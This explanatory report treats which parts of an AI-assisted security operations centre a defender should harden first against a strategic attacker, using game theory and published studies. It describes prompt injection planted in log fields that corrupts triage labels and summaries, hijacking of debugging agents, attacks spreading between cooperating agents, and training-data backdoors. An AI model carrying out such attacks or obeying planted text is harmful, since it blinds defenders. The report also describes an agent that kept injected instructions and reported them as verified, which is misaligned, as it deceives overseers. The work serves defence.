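# Which parts of an AI-assisted defence to harden first against a strategic attacker

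## The parts of an AI-assisted defence and the problem of a limited budget

An AI-assisted defence is a security system in which AI models or agents do some of the detecting, judging or responding. Security teams have automated parts of this work for many years, mostly with fixed rules. More recently, they have begun using large language models (the kind behind chatbots) to read evidence and agents to respond. Agents are programs built around such a model that can plan a task and act on other software without a person at each step.

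The defence is also a target. An intruder who blinds its sensors or misleads its models can work undetected, and one who takes over an agent gains the agent's powers. A part of the defence is anything that an attacker can attack, and a defender can harden, separately from the rest. Few defenders can afford to harden every part, so they have to choose which ones to harden, and the attacker may be watching what they choose.

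### A security operations centre with seven parts

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and equipment that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. A company that has automated most of its SOC might have seven parts to protect.

Log collection comes first. Laptops, servers and firewalls keep records of logins, commands and connections. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers these records in one place and runs detection rules over them to raise alerts. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts on a Windows network, and so cannot see what happens on the other two.

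Alerts then go to the triage model, which sorts them into those to ignore and those to act on. Two response agents handle the alerts that need action. The endpoint-response agent can cut a laptop or server off from the network, and the identity-response agent can end a user's sessions or disable an account. Older response software (SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response) does similar things by following written playbooks. ASD warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat normal behaviour as an attack and interrupt the business.

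The remaining parts are easier to overlook. A credential store holds the passwords and access tokens that the agents use. An update channel delivers model updates and new detection rules. A human approver must agree before the agents take their most disruptive actions.

### One alert, from log entry to action

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, built a small prototype of such a pipeline and traced a case through it. In that case, someone has phished a finance analyst's password and logged in to the analyst's workstation, which then requests a login ticket in connection with a finance database server that the analyst has never used.

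The log entry contains little information on its own, so the software puts it into a standard format and adds the user's privilege level, the server's importance (9 out of 10) and the lack of any earlier access. A language model then proposes explanations and gives each a confidence score. It assigns 0.74 to the use of stolen credentials to reach another machine, 0.52 to the abuse of login tickets to gain privileges, and 0.21 to a harmless misconfiguration. A conventional program checks each explanation against a map of the network and discards the misconfiguration, because no service or scheduled task belongs to that user.

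The prototype then chooses a response by scoring each action as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. Isolating the workstation scores 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599, disabling the user's account scores 0.498, and only monitoring scores 0.105. The whole sequence takes about half a second, nearly all of it in the language model.

In the company's SOC, the endpoint-response agent carries out the selected action by drawing a token from the credential store and isolating the machine. Roy and Singh send high-impact responses to an analyst and let the others proceed. If the company sets its threshold between the estimated disruption of the two leading actions, isolation goes ahead at once, while disabling the account, which is estimated to be twice as disruptive, waits for human approval. The update channel delivered both the rule that raised the alert and the model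 used to assess it, although the channel does not appear in this timeline.

The prototype ran on a sample of 5,000 logged events and a made-up network of 50 nodes, and its responses were dry runs, so it shows the order of the steps but little about their reliability. There is better evidence on the reliability of triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts and let them search the surrounding logs. Of these alerts, 225 came from a real attack sequence in recorded data. Each of five standard ways of organising the agent's reasoning missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their own design, in which one agent must commit to a verdict, a second challenges it and a third judges between them, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

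An alert closed at triage may never be looked at again, so a miss there can keep later defences from acting on the attack. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five standard approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, so a gap in log collection led to wrong verdicts at the next step. The test was narrow (220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors), and nobody in it was trying to fool the model. Deliberate attacks on security models have been measured separately.

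### What hardening means for each part

Hardening is spending that makes a part costlier to compromise or less damaging once compromised. What the money buys depends on the part.

Hardening a model usually means training it to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists the main remedies under "component hardening". SecAlign and StruQ further train a model to keep to its original instructions when later text contradicts them. Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above outside data.

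The survey's other group of measures protects tools, the functions through which an agent acts. Several concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools:

- ETDI attaches cryptographic signatures and version numbers to tool definitions, so that nobody can quietly alter one.
- MCP Context Protector sits between agent and tool, requires a manual review and checks the tool's descriptions and responses.
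- MCP Safety Audit examines tools for behaviour an attacker could exploit.
- MCIP adds logging to the protocol, along with a model trained to spot threats in its use.
- Anthropic's Connectors Directory is a curated list of tools that have passed a review.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested these measures mostly against simplified threats. Instruction-hierarchy training, for instance, does not deal with attacks in which a malicious tool's output overrides that of another tool. But signing tools is a method that also works for the company's update channel. If every model file and rule set needs a valid signature, an attacker who controls the download server still cannot install his own.

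The obvious way to harden the two response agents is to narrow their permissions. An endpoint-response agent that can isolate laptops but not database servers is just as easy to hijack but less useful to the hijacker. Credentials can expire quickly and stay in a vault that the agent's own code never reads. The survey lists both measures under headings other than component hardening, but they fit the definition used here. Adding a human check also fits, although people who face too many approval requests begin to approve them blindly. ASD (2026) recommends minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring for agents in cyber defence. Hardening log collection means closing blind spots and promptly copying records to a central store where an intruder cannot edit or delete them.

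### The allocation problem

Number the parts from 1 to $n$; the company has $n = 7$. Hardening part $i$ costs $c_i$. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the company hardens the part and 0 if it doesn't (with finer choices, $x_i$ can be an amount of effort). With a budget $B$, the company can afford any plan $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i \le B.$$

The attacker can choose an option $a$, such as compromising one part, compromising several in sequence, or staying away. $L(a,x)$ is the loss the company suffers when the attacker takes option $a$ against plan $x$, and $K(a,x)$ is the option's cost to the attacker. Retraining a model mostly raises $K$, while narrowing an agent's permissions mostly lowers $L$. The residual loss, $R(x)$, is the loss the attacker can still cause after hardening. The company must find the plan within its budget that has the smallest $R(x)$.

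A defender can also compare parts by their leverage, which is the extra loss an attacker can cause by compromising a part, divided by the cost of compromising it. If control of the credential store adds $2 million to the damage and costs $400,000 to obtain, its leverage is 5. Leverage alone does not determine the order in which to harden parts, because some parts cost far more to harden than others and the attacker can strike elsewhere once a part is hardened.

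### Why an attacker differs from an accident

To calculate $R(x)$, the company needs to know which $a$ it will face. A set of probabilities is enough for accidents, but not for a strategic attacker, who learns about the defence and chooses the attack that gains the most against it. The invented figures below cover three of the seven parts. To simplify the comparison, each part causes the same loss whether it fails by accident or by attack.

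| Part | Yearly chance of accidental failure | Loss if it fails | Expected accidental loss | Attacker's cost | Attacker's net gain | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log collection | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 4 |
| Triage model | 30% | $600,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 3 |
| Update channel | 1% | $3,000,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | 6 |

Suppose the company can afford to harden only one part, and that hardening makes the part immune. If accidents are the only threat, the company should harden log collection, because doing so cuts the expected yearly loss from $410,000 to $210,000. The update channel is the lowest priority because it almost never fails.

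If an attacker can choose one part to compromise, instead of parts failing by chance, and his gain equals the company's loss, he will choose the update channel. Hardening only log collection or only the triage model leaves the residual loss at $3 million. Hardening the update channel makes the triage model his best target and reduces the residual loss to $600,000. The company should therefore harden the update channel first, the triage model second and log collection last, which reverses the ranking for accidents.

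Kim and colleagues cite, for component hardening, the principle that a system is only as secure as its weakest component. The example complicates this principle because, if "weakest" means cheapest to break, the weakest part in the table is log collection, which the attacker ignores.

Which part to harden first depends heavily on the attacker's costs, which are changing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents make each attempt so cheap that criminals can profit from low success rates across thousands of victims. It is a position paper, and the attacker it describes wants to maximise total profit rather than ruin one company. Such an attacker spreads a budget over many targets and looks for the best return per dollar, which leverage measures. Once the update channel is hardened, this attacker would turn to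 log collection (leverage 4) rather than the triage model (leverage 3), even though the triage model yields more from any single victim.

Researchers on physical security had already drawn the same distinction between chance and choice. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both versions of the problem for a set of sites, assuming that damage falls linearly with spending. The best policy against chance concentrates money where each dollar does the most good, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads money to reduce the worst damage the opponent could cause. Neither policy matches the common practice of spending in proportion to risk.

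*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) proves that, with enough assets to protect, defence achieves more against an optimal attacker than against a random one. This is because an optimal attacker targets the valuable assets that the defender has spent the budget protecting, while random attacks mostly hit undefended ones. The seven parts of an AI-assisted defence may be too few for the result to apply.

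Even a good estimate of where an attack will come can become wrong once the attacker learns of it, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking. He skips the top two because the defender will be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and picks the middle one. The attacks that the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

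Game theory has a name for what the attacker does in these examples. A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player has done. If the attacker gains what the company loses, his best response to plan $x$ is the option $a^*(x)$ that maximises $L(a,x) - K(a,x)$, and the residual loss is

$$R(x) = L(a^*(x), x).$$

The company's problem is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other observes that commitment before choosing. The company moves first because it has to install its hardening before the attack. For each plan it can afford, it works out the attacker's best response and the resulting loss, then picks the plan with the lowest loss. With three parts and one purchase, this means comparing three plans. Larger cases need optimisation models built for the purpose.

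*Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) models a site with an outer and an inner ring of sensors. The chance of catching an intruder on a path is the chance that the outer sensor detects him, plus the chance that the outer sensor misses him and the inner one detects him. The intruder sees how much the defender has spent on each sensor and takes the path with the lowest chance of detection, so the defender divides the budget to make that lowest chance as high as possible.

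The assumption that the attacker sees the defence needs some care, because the best defence depends on what he can find out. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can carry out one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both to 200,000. If the attacker can learn nothing more, he tries B, and the defender should protect against B alone, which saves an expected 540,000 lives, against 480,000 for splitting the defence. If he can discover beforehand whether B would work, 40% of the time he learns that it would not and switches to A. Splitting the defence then saves more, an expected 576,000 lives against 540,000 for defending against B alone. If he can research both plans, the danger falls, because 28% of the time he finds that neither would succeed and does not attack.

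## What an attacker gains by compromising each part

To estimate the loss $L(a,x)$ for an attack on a given part, the company has to know what the attacker can do once he controls that part. Four properties account for most of it:

- Reach is how many machines, accounts and other parts of the defence the compromise affects.
- Concealment is how well it hides the rest of the attack.
- Persistence is how long the advantage lasts, including after the company has started to clean up.
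- Permission to act is what the part can do to other systems without further consent.

### Log collection and the triage model

An attacker who controls log collection can delete or withhold the records of his activity. This gives him no power over other systems, but every later part of the defence relies on those records. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested mostly dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no results.

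An attacker can also exploit the logs without compromising log collection. A web server records the addresses that visitors request and the usernames they try, so anyone who can send traffic to the company's website can write text that the triage model will later read.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text misleads a model. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label log entries, summarise incidents and recommend remedies. Each test used 200 synthetic entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing, and the planted text went into one field of each attack entry. They assumed an attacker who had no credentials and did not know the model's exact instructions. They tested four kinds of text, namely a direct order to ignore instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the formatting around trusted material, and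 an order disguised as encoded data. Combining the three jobs, four kinds of text and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions.

Blunt orders and disguised orders never changed a triage label. When the model had no defence, false claims of authority got 68% of attacks labelled benign, and imitated formatting corrupted 96% of summaries. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of them explicitly labelled the attack benign, so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed them.

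Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest. A strategic attacker, however, would use whichever kind of text works best. Taking the highest rate in each set of conditions gives a different picture:

| Defence | Triage labels | Summaries | Remedies | Average over all kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
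| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marking plus a fixed choice of outputs | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

Fixed outputs have the best average, but for triage labels, marking alone does better against the attacker's best choice. The sampling error on these rates is roughly ±7 to 9 percentage points, so the gap between 17% and 33% is probably real, but the gap between 35% and 38% could easily be chance.

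An attacker who misleads the triage model can hide his activity, usually for one event at a time, because he has to plant the text again for the next one. Pandey and Bhujang tested a model that could not use tools, and they did not measure how much longer an intruder would have stayed or what he would have taken. OpenAI has also superseded the model, gpt-4o-mini, and results of this kind age quickly. Their simulator, built from earlier findings on prompt injection, predicted that blunt orders would suppress 92% of undefended alerts, but the actual figure was zero. A company that takes its attack probabilities from old papers could be wrong by as much.

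### The response agents

Planted text is more dangerous when the model that reads it can also act. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this on debugging agents, which read cloud logs and run commands to fix faults. Like security agents, they read untrusted text and have real permissions.

Shah placed 32 malicious entries and 10 harmless ones in real Amazon cloud resources and ran each entry five times on each of eight models, giving 160 malicious trials per model for each set of instructions. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. A trial counted as a hijack if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

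| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
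| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The attacks affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 despite its 0% result. It issued dangerous commands that it had devised itself in 19.4% of malicious trials, but in none of its 50 trials on harmless entries. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 18% of harmless trials, slightly more often than in malicious ones, so there is no sign that the attacks raised its overall rate. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials yet still issued dangerous commands in some, so recognising an attack did not guarantee safety.

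Filters that scan an agent's inputs did badly. Microsoft's and an open-source one each caught 1 of the 32 malicious entries, and Google's caught none, although all three recognised the same text once Shah removed the log formatting around it. Checking the commands the agent tried to issue worked better, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns. Shah calls this a partial success but gives no success rate. Shah also proposes, but did not test, rules that let an agent read freely, require approval for changes and block the riskiest commands outright.

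Developers have since released successors to at least six of the eight models. Meta has moved from Llama to Muse Spark, OpenAI to GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI to Kimi K3. Google has moved past Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic now offers Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The table still shows how widely models can differ, but a company would have to test whichever model it runs.

### Why a success rate is not leverage

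A high hijack rate makes a part cheap to compromise, which is only half of leverage. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $k$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. He needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so a compromise costs him $k/p$. If it adds $\Delta L$ to the company's loss, the leverage of the part is

$$\frac{\Delta L}{k/p} = \frac{p\,\Delta L}{k}.$$

If an attempt costs $100, succeeds at the 68% rate for undefended triage labels, and leads to an invented extra loss of $20,000 from a hidden intrusion, the triage model's leverage is 0.68 × 20,000 / 100 = 136. If the endpoint-response agent has the 8.8% hijack rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and a hijacker can cause a $1 million outage by isolating payment servers, its leverage at the same cost per attempt is 0.088 × 1,000,000 / 100 = 880. The agent therefore has more than six times the triage model's leverage, even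 though attempts against it succeed only about one-eighth as often.

Pandey and Bhujang measured $p$ for a triage model and Shah measured it for debugging agents, but none of them measured $\Delta L$. The company has to estimate $\Delta L$ from which of its servers the agent can isolate and what an hour without them costs. The formula also leaves out the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone, which would make a low success rate a stronger deterrent than it appears here.

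### Position among cooperating agents

An attacker can also reach a response agent through another agent, and how far he gets depends partly on how the agents exchange messages. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not message each other. In a mesh, each agent receives messages from several others. The company's triage model feeds two response agents, forming a short chain that forks at the end. If the company added a coordinating agent to direct all three, the arrangement would become a star.

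In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones in groups of five and counted how many later decisions changed. In a star of agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, altering the central agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own later ones. Altering up to three outer agents changed almost nothing, and altering all four changed about 13.5% of the centre's final decisions. In chains, altering an agent nearer the final decision generally had more effect. With one Gemma model, altering the first agent changed 17% of later decisions and altering the fourth changed 30%. The agents all did the same job, such as predicting a person's income, and the planted answers were prejudiced rather than malicious. The direction of these results is more likely to carry over to a SOC than their size.

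A simple model of persuasion shows why the centre matters so much. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, borrowed it from research on how people form opinions, and found that it closely matched the behaviour of groups of language-model agents. Let $b_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to the attacker's preferred verdict in round $t$. In the next round it becomes

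$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's initial belief and $\gamma_i$ is its stubbornness, or how firmly it holds to that belief. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much of its latest view the agent keeps, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its trust it gives to agent $j$.

Suppose five agents form a star. The four honest ones start at 0 with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0$, and the attacker's agent always stays at 1. If the attacker controls the centre, the outer agents are connected only to his agent and settle at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If he controls one outer agent, the centre averages that agent's value with those of the three honest outer agents. Writing $c$ for the centre's final value and $l$ for that of each honest outer agent, $c = 0.8(1+3l)/4$ and $l = 0.8c$. Solving these gives $c \approx 0.38$ and $l \approx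 0.31$, so the attacker wins over the group only if he controls the centre.

Raising the honest agents' stubbornness to 0.5 lowers the figure for a central attacker from 0.8 to 0.5. But stubborn agents also reach agreement less easily, so Abedini and colleagues prefer to reduce agents' trust in a suspicious neighbour.

In experiments with compromised agents, the ranking of layouts is less consistent. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, compromised three agents in groups running gpt-4o-mini. On one question-answering test with no defence, the attack succeeded 50.3% of the time in a star, 42.3% in a chain and 33.0% in a tree. When the attack came through the agents' tools, it succeeded most often in the chain, at 48.0%, compared with 43.6% in the star.

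*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in which one faulty agent reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in groups of equals and 23.7% in chains. The smaller drop in hierarchies seems to contradict the finding about centres, but the faulty agent there was always a subordinate, such as a debater, and a sound agent above it could compare its answer with others. The central agent contains errors while it is sound but spreads them once an attacker controls it, which is a reason to harden it before its subordinates.

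Upstream agents also matter because they read material from outside, and agents with more power act on what they pass along. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could use an exposed upstream agent to make a privileged one carry out the attacker's instructions in 40% to 78% of attempts. Averaged over three software frameworks and three models, the rate was 64% when the agents were connected in a star and 51% in a mesh. The choice of model mattered at least as much, with averages from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the company's SOC, the triage model is the exposed upstream agent. It has no permission to isolate anything, but an attacker who controls its output may be able to use the permissions of the agents that trust it.

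Dividing work among agents with narrow permissions can also create risks. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious user rather than a hijacked agent. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks when working alone, 38% when a coordinator divided the work between two specialists, and 5% when the coordinator used a single executor. The rate was apparently higher with two specialists because each saw only a harmless-looking step. No layout was safest in every test, and the size and direction of the effect depended on the task and the model. The company should still narrow its agents' permissions, but each agent needs to see enough of the case to recognise an order that makes no sense.

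The effects of a compromise can outlast the compromised agent. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *INFA-GUARD* that honest agents that had been misled kept spreading the error after the defence had dealt with the attacker's agents. When the defence did not also correct the misled agents, attack success after three rounds was 11 percentage points higher for attacks on memory and 30 points higher for attacks through tools. Shared memory also makes it much harder to return to a clean state (*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, 2026). After a hijack, the company would have to replace the hijacked agent and check the case notes that its agents share.

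### The credential store and the human approver

An attacker who steals the tokens in the credential store can isolate machines and disable accounts himself, without having to fool the triage model or either response agent. His commands also bypass any checks on the agents' commands. He can do anything with the tokens that he could do by hijacking either agent, so the loss from compromising the store is at least as large as the loss from compromising either one. The logs record his actions under the agents' names, so they look like ordinary responses. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a single theft but do little against an attacker who can keep stealing new ones.

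This argument is based on how such a store works, not on an experiment. The store's value as a target also depends on how hard it is to break into. It could be hard enough that one of the agents is the better target.

The human approver controls the most disruptive actions. An attacker who steals the approver's account can approve those actions, or withhold approval from the ones that would contain him. He may also be able to mislead the approver without stealing the account, because an approver with many cases to read will often rely on a model's summary. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text corrupted summaries more easily than any other output. They did not test human readers, some of whom would presumably have checked the original log.

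An approver also needs the power to stop an action, not just object to it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent gave one agent permission to write files and made another a read-only reviewer. The reviewer correctly warned that a set of instructions contained a live injection. The coordinator passed the warning to the agent with write permission, which kept the poisoned instructions and reported them as verified. We can't tell from a single run how often this happens, but a correct warning can fail when the agent that receives it is free to ignore it.

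### The update channel and the training data

An attacker who compromises a supplier's update channel can send malicious code to the supplier's customers. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. They did so before SolarWinds signed the software, so the updates carried a valid signature. Signature checks therefore don't protect customers against someone who has already got into a supplier's build system.

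SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The update channel reached many more networks than the attackers chose to exploit, so the number of installations is a poor guide to the loss. Such a compromise can also stay hidden for months. The first malicious updates went out in March 2020, and the public learned of them in December.

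The other incident was an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for Falcon, its intrusion-detection software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, many of which needed repair by hand. An attacker who controlled the update channel could cause a similar outage, although one who wanted to stay hidden, as the SolarWinds attackers did, would avoid anything so conspicuous.

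The company's update channel also delivers models, and an attacker can corrupt a model before it reaches the channel by planting documents in its training data. These documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Researchers previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

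*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models to a similar degree at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. A company that fine-tunes a triage model on its own past alerts therefore cannot count on the volume of clean alerts to protect it.

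The result mostly concerns the effort side of leverage, since it suggests that the effort an attacker needs does not grow with the size of the model. It does not measure how much a backdoor in a triage model would harm the company, or how easily an attacker could get 250 documents past a supplier's checks. The largest model in the test was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. However, a backdoor would last longer than planted log text, because it stays in the model until somebody retrains or replaces it.

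### The seven parts compared

The ratings below are judgements about the loss if an attacker succeeds in compromising each part of the company's SOC. They leave out the other side of leverage, which is the resources the attacker needs to get in. Each part is rated separately, although a weakness that several parts share could give an attacker all of them at once.

| Part | Reach | Concealment | Persistence | Permission to act | Basis |
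|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log collection | Wide: every part that relies on the records | High | Until someone notices the gap; lost records may be gone for good | None | Triage tests with missing records |
| Triage model | Wide: every alert it sorts, and the agents that trust it | High | One decision for planted text; until replacement for a backdoor | None directly | Tests on one superseded model; loss not measured |
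| Endpoint-response agent | Every machine it may isolate | Low if it causes outages; higher if it merely fails to act | Until the company stops it and corrects what it passed on | High: isolates machines | Tests on similar agents; loss not measured |
| Identity-response agent | Every account it may disable | Low if it locks people out; higher if it merely fails to act | Until the company stops it and corrects what it passed on | High: ends sessions and disables accounts | Same tests as for the endpoint agent |
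| Credential store | Everything that the stored tokens open | High: actions appear under the agents' names | Until the company revokes the tokens and closes the way in | Very high: the powers of both agents | Reasoning only |
| Update channel | Very wide: every part that accepts its updates | High for a quiet change, none for a crash | Months in the SolarWinds case | Very high: whatever the updated software may do | Two real incidents |
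| Human approver | The most disruptive actions | Moderate: approval makes an action look legitimate | One decision if deceived; longer if the account is stolen | High: releases or blocks those actions | Reasoning, plus tests of model summaries |

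## Finding the parts whose loss breaks the defence

Compromising one part also affects the parts that depend on it, so the company needs to know how its seven parts are connected. It can diagram these connections in two ways.

In a dependency network, each part is a node, and a link joins two parts that rely on each other. The company's triage model is linked to log collection, the update channel and both response agents. The credential store and the human approver are each linked to both agents, and the update channel is also linked to log collection. The network shows which parts can still work together after others fail, but not what an attacker could do with a part he controls. The credential store therefore looks minor because it has only two links.

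In an attack graph, the nodes are positions an attacker can hold and the arrows are the steps between them. Each route leads from an entry point to a goal. One route on the company's graph runs from planted log text to the triage model, then to the endpoint-response agent, then to the payment servers. Another runs through the credential store. The graph shows which routes hardening would close, but it omits any step that nobody has thought of, and it does not show how well the defence works after a loss. People also use the term loosely. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and trees that found over 90 definitions.

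### When the attacker removes nodes

In *How do you defend a network?*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) worked out which nodes to protect in a dependency network. The defender protects some nodes at a cost of $c_D$ each. The attacker sees which nodes are protected, then chooses which to attack at a cost of $c_A$ each. A protected node always survives, while an unprotected node that he attacks always disappears along with its links.

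The remaining network may be in several pieces. A piece of $x$ connected nodes has value $f(x)$, and the value of the network is the sum over its pieces. The function $f$ is convex, which means each extra node adds more value than the one before. With $f(x) = x^2$, four connected nodes are worth 16 but two separate pairs are worth only 8 in total, so an attacker gains a lot by splitting the network. The defender wants to maximise the remaining value minus the cost of protection. The attacker wants to minimise the remaining value plus his own costs.

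Their simplest example is a star with a hub and three outer nodes. Let $f(x) = x^2$ and $c_D = 3.5$. The best defence depends on the cost of an attack as follows:

| Cost of attacking a node | Defender protects | Attacker removes | Value left | Value left minus defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All four nodes | Nothing | 16 | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | Nothing | The hub | 3 | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | The hub | One outer node | 9 | 5.5 |
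| 7 to 13 | The hub | Nothing | 16 | 12.5 |
| Above 13 | Nothing | Nothing | 16 | 16 |

The intact star is worth 4² = 16. Removing the hub leaves three isolated nodes worth 1 each, so the attack destroys 16 − 3 = 13 in value. If attacking a node costs more than 13, even the hub isn't worth attacking, and the defender has no reason to pay for protection.

The threshold is 5 because the attacker can still remove outer nodes when the hub is protected. Removing the first destroys 7 in value (16 − 9), the second 5 (9 − 4) and the third 3 (4 − 1). If an attack costs less than 5, he removes at least two of them, which leaves the defender with at most 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 after paying to protect the hub. That is worse than giving up the hub and keeping 3. If an attack costs less than 1, the attacker removes every unprotected node, even isolated ones, so the defender keeps something only by protecting all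 four (16 − 14 = 2).

In this star, as attacks get cheaper, the best defence changes from protecting nothing to protecting the hub, then back to nothing, and finally to everything. A fall in attack cost from 8 to 4, for example, makes protecting the hub a waste of money. So Zhuo and colleagues' argument that AI agents are cutting the cost of attacks does not by itself imply that a defender should harden more parts.

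### Separators and transversals

A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits a network into more pieces. A separator is essential if removing only some of its nodes would leave fewer pieces. A transversal is a set of nodes that includes at least one member of each separator on a list. Because protection is perfect, protecting one node of a separator blocks it, so protecting a transversal blocks the whole list. A transversal is minimal if dropping any node from it would leave some separator unblocked.

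Dziubiński and Goyal prove that a defender who protects anything should protect either every node or a minimal transversal, which is a set that includes at least one node from each separator the defence blocks and has no node it could drop. The defender can choose to leave some separators open. Protecting one node beyond the transversal would only keep that node from being removed individually. Since value is convex, if protecting that node is worthwhile, protecting the remaining nodes is worth even more, so the defender should protect them all.

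The company can apply this to its own seven parts, which are worth 7² = 49 together if $f(x) = x^2$. Removing one part without splitting the network destroys 49 − 36 = 13. The network has three essential separators:

| Parts removed | What is left | Value left | Value destroyed per part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage model | Log collection with the update channel; the other four parts together | 4 + 16 = 20 | 29 |
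| Both response agents | Log collection, triage model and update channel together; credential store alone; approver alone | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 19 |
| Triage model, credential store and approver | Log collection with the update channel; each agent alone | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 14.3 |

If attacking a part costs 17, only the attacks in the top two rows are profitable for the attacker. The smallest transversal of these attacks is the triage model plus either response agent. Protecting that pair deters the attacker altogether and leaves the company with 49 − 2$c_D$, which is better than having no defence if protecting a part costs less than 14.5.

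If the company can afford to protect only one part, it should protect none. With no protection, the attacker removes the triage model, which takes little effort and leaves 20. If the company protects the triage model, he does more damage by removing both response agents, which leaves 11.

The answer depends on how the company draws the network. Suppose the update channel also supplies the response agents' models, which adds two links. The triage model is then no longer a separator, because log collection can still reach the agents through the update channel. At an attack cost of 17, removing both response agents is the only worthwhile attack, and protecting either one deters it. If the company had left those two links off its drawing, it would have protected two parts when one was enough. The analysis treats every link as a usable connection, so it cannot show whether an update channel could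 really do the triage model's work.

### Key nodes and well-connected nodes

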